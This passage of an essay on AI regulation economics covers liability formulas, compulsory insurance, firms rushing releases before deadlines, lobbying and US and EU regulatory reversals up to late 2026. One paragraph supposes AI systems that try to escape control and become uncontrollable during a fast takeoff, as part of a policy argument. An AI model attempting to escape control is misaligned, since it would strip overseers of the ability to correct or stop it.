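Suppose M and H are both $10 million and F is 3. The developer would owe $20 million for a harm that involved none of these conditions, $540 million for one that involved three, and about $131 billion for one that involved all eight. Because each condition triples the damages, developers would have a strong reason not to add another dangerous feature to a system that already had several.

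Hanson's formula gives judges and juries less discretion than Weil's, which Weil says was Hanson's aim. Juries would not have to estimate the chance of extinction. But Weil objects that the formula treats all eight conditions as equally important and that many of them are matters of degree. A jury would still have to decide whether a model that helps write its successor's code counts as improving itself, and under these numbers a yes would triple the damages.

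Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI will probably cause extinction, said he could see Hanson's scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide. A 2023 reply on the blog *Bayesian Investor* favours the scheme over a pause in AI research, despite an initial reaction that it would amount to a near-total ban. Both Hanson's formula and Weil's depend on developers expecting near misses. If a takeoff lasted only a few weeks, a system might pass from harmless to uncontrollable without first trying to escape and failing, and a developer that expected this would have little reason to fear either formula.

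### Making developers pay in advance

A developer could instead pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory liability insurance, and require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it could afford a policy or show that it had enough money of its own. This would also restrain a company whose leaders dismissed the danger, because they would have to persuade an insurer to cover the model.

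Trout cites studies of environmental damage which found strong evidence that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they might cause, and that compulsory insurance can help. But insurance can also weaken a company's incentive to be careful, since someone else will pay. Insurers have to offset this by checking what the company does and charging more for worse behaviour. Trout thinks they would do this best if the law specifically required cover for catastrophes, and if a single specialised insurer, ideally jointly owned by the developers, provided it.

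A more basic limit on insurance is the amount it covers. Weil told Filan that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, which would pay for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Existing policies also exclude many of the relevant disasters, such as failures of critical infrastructure. Weil would therefore use insurance for risks up to the maximum cover a developer could obtain, and punitive damages for risks beyond that.

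Governments already act as insurers of last resort for terrorism and nuclear accidents. Trout proposed in 2024 that the US government do the same for AI and charge developers a compulsory fee each time they train a large model. To set the fee, an agency would regularly survey independent experts and the developers themselves about the chance of various disasters. It would pay respondents more for answers that were more common than other respondents had predicted. This method is designed to make honesty the best strategy. The government would spend the fees on safety research.

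For extinction, the fee would in effect be a tax, since no one would be left to receive a payout. Its great advantage over punitive damages is that developers would pay it even if there were never a near miss. But the fee has to depend on how safe a model is, which is hard to judge in advance. Trout notes that the US charged nuclear operators based on their plants' power output, which gave them no reason to run a given plant more safely. A fee based on the size of an AI model would have the same flaw.

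Friedman would instead make the other developers pay when one of them causes more damage than it can cover. If a developer that could pay $25 billion caused a $125 billion disaster, its competitors would share the remaining $100 billion according to how risky each was. Friedman suggests measuring that risk by computing power, model size and revenue, among other things. The developer responsible would normally have to use up its own money first, so that it couldn't simply pass the cost on.

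When developers restrain themselves to forestall a law, four careful companies may satisfy Congress and ignore a fifth that free-rides on their restraint. Under shared liability, the fifth company's recklessness could cost the other four $100 billion, so they would have good reason to inspect it, share safety tools with it and press it to slow down. They also understand the technology better than most regulators do. But if the formula used only the measures Friedman names, a developer's share of the liability would depend more on its size than on its care. And the industry as a whole still couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic.

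## When an expected rule makes firms hurry or lobby instead

A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes can pay less by being more careful. When a firm expects a new rule, though, acting before the rule takes effect is sometimes cheaper than taking more care. If the rule covers only what firms do after a certain date, anything they finish earlier is exempt.

In North Carolina, a proposal for stricter rules on draining wetlands temporarily increased the damage that regulators wanted to prevent. After state regulators proposed the rules in 1999, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they normally did in a year, according to *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003).

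### Cutting down trees before the woodpeckers arrive

The study mainly concerns the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that nests in old pine trees. Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners may not damage the habitat of an endangered animal that lives on their land, but they can legally avoid this restriction by cutting down the old pines before the woodpeckers move in. A 1996 guide for home builders called this the "scorched earth" technique.

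Lueck and Michael's model implies that an owner who cares only about money will cut early when

C < g × d × L

An owner gains by cutting trees early if C < g × d × L. C is what the owner loses by cutting before the best age, g is the chance that woodpeckers will move in, d is the chance that the government will then find them, and L is what the restrictions would cost. Estimates of L ranged from $30,000 to $200,000 per woodpecker colony. If an owner expected L to be $100,000, g to be 25 per cent and d to be 80 per cent, cutting early would pay whenever it cost less than $20,000.

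Better enforcement makes the problem worse in this model because it raises d. A credible rule can therefore encourage firms to escape it as well as prepare for it.

To test the model, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina, all of them potential woodpecker habitat. Surveyors visited each plot in the mid-1980s and again about five years later. By the second visit, the owners had harvested 385 of the plots. Lueck and Michael counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, since the birds may travel that far to find a new home. They controlled for the trees' age, species and value, the quality of the site and the type of owner.

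A plot of 50-year-old trees with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles had a 44 per cent chance of being harvested. The chance rose to 51 per cent with 171 colonies nearby, the average for the counties with the most woodpeckers. Owners in those counties also cut their trees about three years younger than owners in areas with few woodpeckers. The three-year difference probably reflects large changes by a few owners. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average age would fall by three years.

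Lueck and Michael estimate that owners cut about 5,000 to 15,000 acres to avoid the Act, possibly enough for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. The estimates are imprecise, and the number of colonies within 5 miles had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because some of the nearest owners were already under restrictions. The woodpeckers were concentrated in a few counties, so anything else that led owners there to cut early could have produced a similar pattern.

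Later work makes this alternative explanation less likely. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang 2004) also found that owners near woodpeckers were more inclined to cut their trees. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in data from the 1990s. By then the government had roughly halved the area that owners had to protect for each colony and had started a programme to reassure them, so owners had less to fear from the woodpeckers, even though the birds still lived in the same part of the state.

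None of this shows that the Act harmed woodpeckers overall, because the Act also stopped owners from cutting forest where the birds already lived. Lueck and Michael could not estimate how much forest it saved.

### The green paradox

*Public policies against global warming* (Sinn, 2008) applied similar reasoning to fossil fuels. Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel, its owner expects a price of $77 next year, and money invested elsewhere earns 10 per cent. Selling now and waiting are then equally profitable. If lawmakers plan a carbon tax that would reduce what the owner receives next year to $72, the owner does better to sell now. When many owners do this, the current price falls and people burn more oil. Climate policy that tightens gradually can therefore increase emissions before it reduces them, an effect economists call the green paradox.

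Some of the best evidence that firms hurry before an expected rule comes from Waxman-Markey, a US climate bill that never became law. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, compared oil prices with the bill's daily odds in a prediction market, where people bet on events. When the odds rose, the price of oil for future delivery fell. They estimate that passing the bill would have increased current world oil consumption by 2 to 4 per cent. Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, studied coal prices when the Senate's climate effort collapsed in 2010. He estimates that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, about one day of US emissions at the time.

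Other evidence points the other way. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* examines the period between the announcement and the start of the Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide emissions from American power plants. Coal prices fell, as the theory predicts, and plants may have burned somewhat more coal, but they did not switch to dirtier coal. The study concludes that market conditions and other regulations prevented a green paradox. *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) found that climate policies reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5 per cent between 2015 and 2019.

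Existing stocks and new investments may respond differently to an expected rule, which would help reconcile these results. An owner can sell coal from a stockpile this year instead of next. A new oil field takes years to pay for itself, so a company that expects weaker demand has less reason to develop one. An AI developer might hurry to release a model it has already trained while spending less on a later model that the rule would cover.

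### AI systems released before a deadline

The EU AI Act treats some older systems more leniently than newer ones. The table gives the current dates after a July 2026 amendment. Most of these dates come from the text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and biometrics, or built into certain regulated products.

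| Type of AI | Released before | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| Systems that generate text, images, sound or video | 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | No duty to comply unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | The same |

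For general-purpose models, releasing early helps a developer less than the two extra years suggest. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission says its enforcement powers began only in August 2026. An early release therefore protects a developer mainly in the second year, when breaching the duties could otherwise bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land.

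By that second year, a frontier model from mid-2025 is badly out of date and earns its developer little. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. Either OpenAI did not think the exemption was worth hurrying for, or it could not get the model ready in time.

The incentive is much stronger for high-risk systems because their exemption has no end date, except that systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030. One unit lawfully on the market before the deadline is enough to cover later units of the same type and model, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note on the amendment by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Tech Policy Press that a hiring system released in time might stay outside the law indefinitely.

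Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" in the same article. In a longer quotation in Shadow AI Watch, he argues that companies have the most reason to rush out their riskier systems, because those carry the most obligations. The July amendment also gave them more time to do so by postponing the main deadline for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

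Caroli and Lagodinsky describe an incentive to release early, but nobody seems to have shown that a company moved a release forward to qualify for any of these exemptions. This would be hard to show for general-purpose models, because developers already hurry to beat each other. High-risk systems offer a better test, since their deadline is still a year away. If in late 2027 companies released unusually many hiring systems in Europe but not in the United States, the exemption would be the likely reason.

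### Paying for influence instead of restraint

A firm can also make a law less likely by spending money on politics. In an earlier example, a $150 million testing programme reduced the chance of a law that would cost the developer $2 billion by 10 percentage points, leaving the developer $50 million better off. If $40 million of political spending had the same effect, the developer would be $160 million better off and would not need the testing programme to forestall the law. A $25 million donation would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of the law by 1.25 percentage points.

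Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, each gave $25 million to a network of super PACs called Leading the Future, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws.

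A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a related nonprofit on the condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections.

Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had donated over $180 million to super PACs and related groups before the vote. The totals differ partly because the groups had not spent everything they raised, and Leading the Future alone finished with just over $20 million unspent.

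The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where one candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little if it only wanted a friendlier member of Congress. The spending may also have been a warning to other legislators. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

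The warning became less convincing in November. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, including a Senate candidate in South Carolina who had received $4.8 million in support from groups linked to Leading the Future. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs got much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of losing to them, and that the results have weakened that influence. The same may be true of AI super PACs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

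Direct lobbying costs less and attracts less attention. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same period, the most of any large technology company. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a summary of a *Financial Times* report, says the companies aim to limit regulation and influence the rules on data centres and advanced models.

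Some companies lobby for more oversight, so these totals don't measure opposition to regulation. They also don't show that political spending has replaced restraint, because people at one company can pursue both strategies. OpenAI signed the White House pact in September 2026 while its president was funding Leading the Future. Stronger evidence of replacement would be a developer cutting back on safety work when its political prospects improved. If the election has convinced developers that campaign money does little to stop a law, restraint should now appeal to them more, but so should quiet lobbying.

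### Rules that leave less reason to hurry

The simplest way to prevent a rush is to give firms no lasting advantage for acting early. A rule could cover every model that a developer still offers after the start date, regardless of when it was released. The EU has done this for general-purpose models, though it gives older ones extra time to comply. Lawmakers who want to exempt older systems can set the cut-off at the day they announce the proposal, so that firms gain nothing by hurrying afterward.

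Regulators can also avoid making a rule steadily stricter. Sinn (2007), in *Public Policies against Global Warming*, criticises carbon taxes that rise over time and prefers a constant tax per unit, which gives fossil fuel owners no reason to sell early.

Regulators can protect firms that take care before a rule arrives. Under the Safe Harbor programme that began in 1995, landowners agree to maintain the number of woodpeckers already on their land. If more arrive, the owners may remove the additional birds' habitat after giving 60 days' notice, according to News From The States. Keeping old trees therefore no longer exposes owners to new restrictions. A similar promise might reassure an AI developer that fears regulators will set a stricter standard if it reveals how cheaply it can test its models.

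Retroactive laws face legal limits. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment. Congress has more freedom to impose retroactive civil duties, but in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) the Supreme Court said that courts should presume Congress did not intend a law to be retroactive unless it clearly says so. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Court held that Congress could not make Eastern Enterprises, which had left the coal business decades earlier, pay for retired miners' health care.

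A rule that covers models still on sale is much easier to justify than a fine for a release that was legal at the time, because the developer can either comply with the rule or withdraw the model.

This approach doesn't work once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't recall other people's copies. Publishing just before a deadline could therefore be irreversible, although fear of a negligence lawsuit might still restrain the developer.

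## How vetoes, repeals and preemption fights weaken the threat

A firm hurries to beat a deadline only if it expects the deadline to hold. Since 2024, governments in the United States and Europe have vetoed, revoked, withdrawn, replaced or postponed several AI rules that developers had reason to expect. Such reversals can change a developer's estimate of how likely a rule is to apply, how severe it will be, when it will start, and who will be able and willing to enforce it.

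Suppose a developer sees a 60 per cent chance that a new rule will apply to it. Breaking the rule would bring a $500 million penalty, and the developer thinks officials would catch and punish a violation half the time. Its expected penalty is $150 million. Halving the chance of the rule, the penalty or the likelihood of enforcement would cut this to $75 million. Postponing the rule by 16 months would cut it only to about $132 million, if money invested elsewhere earns 10 per cent a year. On these figures, delay weakens the threat least, though it may matter more to a developer that expects AI to advance very quickly in those 16 months.

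| Date | Event | What changed for developers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Lower chance of a state safety law |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes President Biden's AI order | Federal reporting duties end |
| February 2025 | European Commission announces the withdrawal of its AI liability proposal | Lower chance of paying damages in Europe |
| July 2025 | Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Higher chance that state laws survive |
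| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | A certain rule, but a milder one |
| December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 | Less certain enforcement by states |
| March 2026 | White House publishes a legislative framework | Higher chance that Congress overrides state laws |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its 2024 AI Act | Milder duties, starting six months later |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposes a policy statement | Less certain enforcement by states |
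| July 2026 | EU postpones its duties for high-risk AI | Start dates move by 12 to 16 months |

### A veto, a revocation and a withdrawal

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit their safety plans to the state's attorney general, and be able to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

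In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He objected to how the bill chose its targets, so a careful reader at an AI company would not have concluded that California had given up on regulating AI. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

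SB 53 doesn't require developers to be able to switch a model off, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer had expected SB 1047 to cost it $500 million and gave the bill a 50% chance of becoming law, for an expected cost of $250 million. If SB 53 costs it $50 million, the developer has every reason to prepare because the rule is certain, but the expected cost it is preparing for is only a fifth as large.

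Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It lasted less than 15 months. A president can revoke a predecessor's order without a vote in Congress, so developers always had reason to doubt that this one would survive a change of party. Trump later called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Companies had also made safety promises at the White House in 2023, but the administration that received them was no longer in office.

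In 2022, the European Commission proposed rules to help people sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims can still sue under national law, and a separate directive on defective products will cover software sold from 9 December 2026.

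The withdrawal mainly affects how likely victims are to win. In the earlier liability example, a developer could spend $2 million on testing to avoid an expected $2.5 million in damages. That spending pays only if victims have at least an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the proposed presumption would have raised their chance from 50 to 85 per cent, the withdrawal removed the developer's financial reason to run the tests.

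### The fight over state laws

After Trump revoked Biden's order, the states became the main source of new American rules for frontier developers. Federal preemption, in which national law or action overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter, could therefore remove many expected rules at once. A federal standard stricter than California's would increase the pressure on developers, while a ban on state laws with no federal standard would nearly eliminate that pressure.

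In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from a budget bill. The margin somewhat overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, which opposes such bans, describes repeated federal attempts to block state AI laws that year, including a threat to put limits on them into the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed.

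Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, directed officials to take several steps:

- The Attorney General would set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.
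- Other agencies would consider giving certain grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, would explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

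None of this repealed a state law. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected legal hurdles and called the order's full impact uncertain in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. SB 53 took effect on schedule, three weeks after the order.

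The order could still weaken enforcement. A state attorney general who might win $1 million from a developer now has to consider whether the case could cost the state far more in federal grants, and may not pursue a minor violation. A developer that expects this has less reason to fear the law, even if no court strikes it down.

But threats against states must also be credible, and the administration has missed its own deadlines. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March 2026. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), written after the Justice Department joined the suit in late April, noted that the Commerce Department had still not released the list. The broadband penalty applies only to states whose laws are on the list, and the communications commission's 90-day deadline starts only when the Commerce Department publishes it.

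The FTC's statement was also late. It was due in March, but the commission did not vote to seek comments on a draft until 1 July. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI Act as its example of a law that is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", although Colorado had replaced that Act seven weeks earlier. EPIC told the commission that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

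The FTC's theory seems to pose little danger to laws like SB 53. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the commission would use its authority over deceptive practices against companies that secretly distort their models' outputs, for instance to promote an ideology. A duty to publish a safety framework doesn't require a developer to change any output. Another part of the executive order poses a greater threat to frontier safety laws. It asks the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information.

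In its framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes the framework as telling Congress both where to act and where not to. The framework had no legal force, but developers could see from it what kind of bill the president would like to sign.

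An analysis published by JD Supra, a legal news service, calls the result "managed conflict". States keep their authority in theory, while federal agencies increasingly say that existing law is enough. A developer might therefore face a state law that is in force, under challenge in court and awaiting a federal replacement all at once.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and it required the systems' developers and users to manage risks and assess the systems' impact. The act did not address catastrophic risk, but it is the clearest case so far of an AI law that never took effect after companies had two years to prepare for it.

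Governor Jared Polis weakened the Colorado AI Act's credibility on the day he signed it. He said then that legislators should amend it to reduce the burden on companies, and he soon formed a working group to propose changes, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators later moved the start date from February to June 2026.

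Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. The law firm Proskauer (2026) advised employers to prepare as though the Act would start on 30 June, but to watch the lawsuit and other developments in case they no longer had to comply. Companies had about two months left to prepare and could not tell whether the work would be wasted.

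Colorado's attorney general then agreed with xAI to pause enforcement. The court ordered him not to act on any violation that occurred up to 14 days after its ruling on xAI's request to block the law. The order also covered any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. He apparently could never act on violations committed during the pause, even after it ended, so companies had no reason to comply early to avoid later enforcement by him.

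Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it. It drops the requirements for risk management and impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when AI is used in important decisions about them, explain unfavorable decisions, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Until 2030, a company that breaks the law will usually get 60 days to fix the problem before the state can act.

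Federal pressure may have sped this up, but it probably wasn't the main cause. Executive Order 14365 specifically criticised Colorado's law, and Proskauer thought the Justice Department's intervention was its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes officials presenting the case as a fight against "woke DEI ideology". But Polis had wanted changes since 2024, EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) mentions failed attempts to amend the law in 2025, and few legislators voted to keep it.

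### Why repeal teaches firms to wait

Morrison Foerster (2026) described the replacement as a last-minute overhaul, made only weeks before the original law would have taken effect. The state no longer required impact assessments, so a company that had finished them had spent money that a competitor saved by doing nothing.

Suppose it costs a firm $100 million to prepare for a law now, or $120 million to do it in a hurry once the law is certain. If it prepares now, it pays $100 million whatever happens. If it waits, it pays $120 million only if the law stands. When q is the chance that the law stands, preparing now is cheaper only if

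100 < q × 120

This requires q to be above about 83 per cent. At 60 per cent, waiting costs an expected $72 million, so the firm saves $28 million on average by waiting.

The firm demands such a high chance because waiting costs it little. If it had to make a final choice today, and being unprepared for a law that stood would cost it $300 million, it would prepare whenever the law had more than a one-in-three chance of standing. At a 60 per cent chance, the firm would prepare if it had to choose now, but wait if it could choose later. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

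The exact threshold depends on what waiting would cost.

| What the firm expects | Chance at which preparing now pays |
|---|---|
| Hurrying costs $120m | Above 83% |
| Hurrying costs $120m, but $40m of the preparation would be useful without the law | Above 75% |
| Hurrying costs $200m | Above 50% |
| Hurrying costs $120m, plus $80m in penalties while the firm catches up | Above 50% |
| Hurrying costs $120m, but not for two years, and money earns 10% a year | Never |

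In the last case, $120 million in two years is worth about $99 million today, so waiting is cheaper even if the law is certain.

A few reversals can change a firm's decision. Suppose a firm has seen ten regulatory deadlines, nine of which held. It might put the chance that the next one holds at 90 per cent. Waiting then has an expected cost of $108 million, so the firm prepares. If two more deadlines slip, the record becomes nine out of twelve, or 75 per cent. The expected cost of waiting falls to $90 million, and the firm waits.

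In 2026, companies that sell hiring software in both Colorado and Europe saw the rules change in both places shortly before a deadline. Colorado replaced its law weeks before the June deadline. An EU amendment then postponed the August deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, with less than a week to go.

Postponing a rule costs firms that prepared early much less than repealing it does. A firm that spent $100 million to be ready for August 2026 spent it 16 months sooner than necessary, losing about $14 million in interest at 10 per cent a year. If the EU had repealed the duties, the firm might have wasted the whole $100 million.

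Waiting may also cause the delay that firms hope for. If most of an industry is unprepared a few months before a deadline, lawmakers have to either penalise most firms or move the date. Each firm is then safer waiting if it expects the others to wait too. The Commission postponed its rules for a different reason, which was that technical standards companies needed were late, but even a justified delay can lead firms to expect more delays.

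Uncertainty about the law gives developers the strongest reason to postpone safety work that they can do quickly. A developer can write a safety framework in a few weeks, so it loses little by waiting until a law requires one. Protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service might take years of work on buildings, hardware and staff, and no amount of money would shorten that to three months. But a law that mostly requires documents, as SB 53 does, gives developers little reason to start this slow work early.

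### Whether safety work suffered

After the reversals, developers no longer have to report safety tests under Biden's order, and companies covered by Colorado's law no longer have to prepare for its impact assessments. EPIC said the new Colorado law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". These legal changes don't show whether companies test less, because a company might keep testing if its customers expect it, or might never have started.

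The claim that companies did less safety work because of a reversal is mostly an inference. It follows from the model of waiting and is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that investment fell when agencies proposed unusual rules. Neither shows that an AI developer cancelled a test after the veto of SB 1047. The most direct evidence is that Anthropic cited the political climate when it loosened its safety policy in February 2026.

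One government's reversal may have little effect on companies that still expect rules from others. Several developers published their first frontier safety frameworks in February 2025, weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. They had promised at the Seoul summit to publish them by then, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models were due to take effect that August.

An experiment could help to show how repealing a rule affects managers' concern about safety. Lee and colleagues found that managers became more concerned after reading about an AI bill, but those managers never learned that the bill had failed. Researchers could repeat the study with another group that reads about both a rule and its repeal. Comparing that group with people who never heard of the rule would show whether the repeal cancels the rule's effect or makes managers less concerned than if they had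 never heard of it.

To study how Colorado's repeal affected real companies, researchers could ask suppliers of hiring software which bias tests they had planned for June 2026 and which they ran. They could then compare suppliers that depended heavily on Colorado customers with those that had few. If the first group dropped a larger share of its planned tests, that would be much stronger evidence that the repeal reduced testing than a general decline would be.

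### Why developers might still expect a law

A developer that abandoned its preparations after the 2024 veto would have faced a signed law a year later, with three months to comply. The failed moratoria should have made developers more confident that such laws would last. The next veto may not be followed by a statute, but both events suggest that a reversal often reduces the chance of regulation less than it first appears to.

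A developer that becomes less careful after a veto can also help bring the bill back, because it gives the bill's supporters an argument for the next attempt. In comments to the FTC, EPIC (2026) argued that all seven companies that made promises at the White House in 2023 had failed to keep them, so state legislators had to step in. EPIC's claim goes further than the audit by Wang and colleagues, which scored only what companies had made public.

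The main federal bill has become less favourable to developers that hoped Congress would protect them from state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft came weeks after a frontier safety bill in Illinois and a White House order on AI security.

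The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The laws affected went well beyond those on catastrophic risk. They included a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content, according to a question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

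In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: frontier AI transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to a press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, this change answered the central concern of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which now supports the bill.

The bill's penalties are also much heavier than California's. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly independent audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to give a government-licensed organisation continuous access to check their safeguards. Each violation could cost up to $1 million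 a day, so a developer that broke one rule for 100 days could owe $100 million. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding of danger to renew an order. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

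As introduced, the bill would have set a ceiling on state law, barring states from adding stricter duties in those three areas. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of the kind of law the bill targeted. On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. State laws that protect people more than the federal law would remain in force, and only weaker ones would be preempted. With a floor, a developer could no longer expect a federal law to free it from a stricter state's rules. It could still argue in court over which law is more protective when, for example, one has higher penalties and the other covers more models.

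None of this had become law by early December. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no action on the FRONTIER Act after the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce them in January 2027.

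By then Democrats should control both chambers. Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* predicts that the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. A Democratic Congress is more likely to pass a strict bill and less likely to preempt state laws without replacing them. But Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

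Any federal law will probably need support from both parties. A Carnegie Endowment review of earlier technologies (2025) finds that major preemption laws have typically been bipartisan, and that Congress rarely takes over an entire policy area. The best time for Congress to override state laws seems to be after conflicting ones have started to multiply but before they are entrenched. AI may be close to that point, which would explain why even the strict proposals contain some preemption. The Senate draft from September, for example, would override state laws, as Stan reported.

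### One regulator or several

Until Congress acts, developers face uncertain rules from several states and the EU. Whether these rules restrain developers more than a single, settled set of rules depends on how much they have in common.

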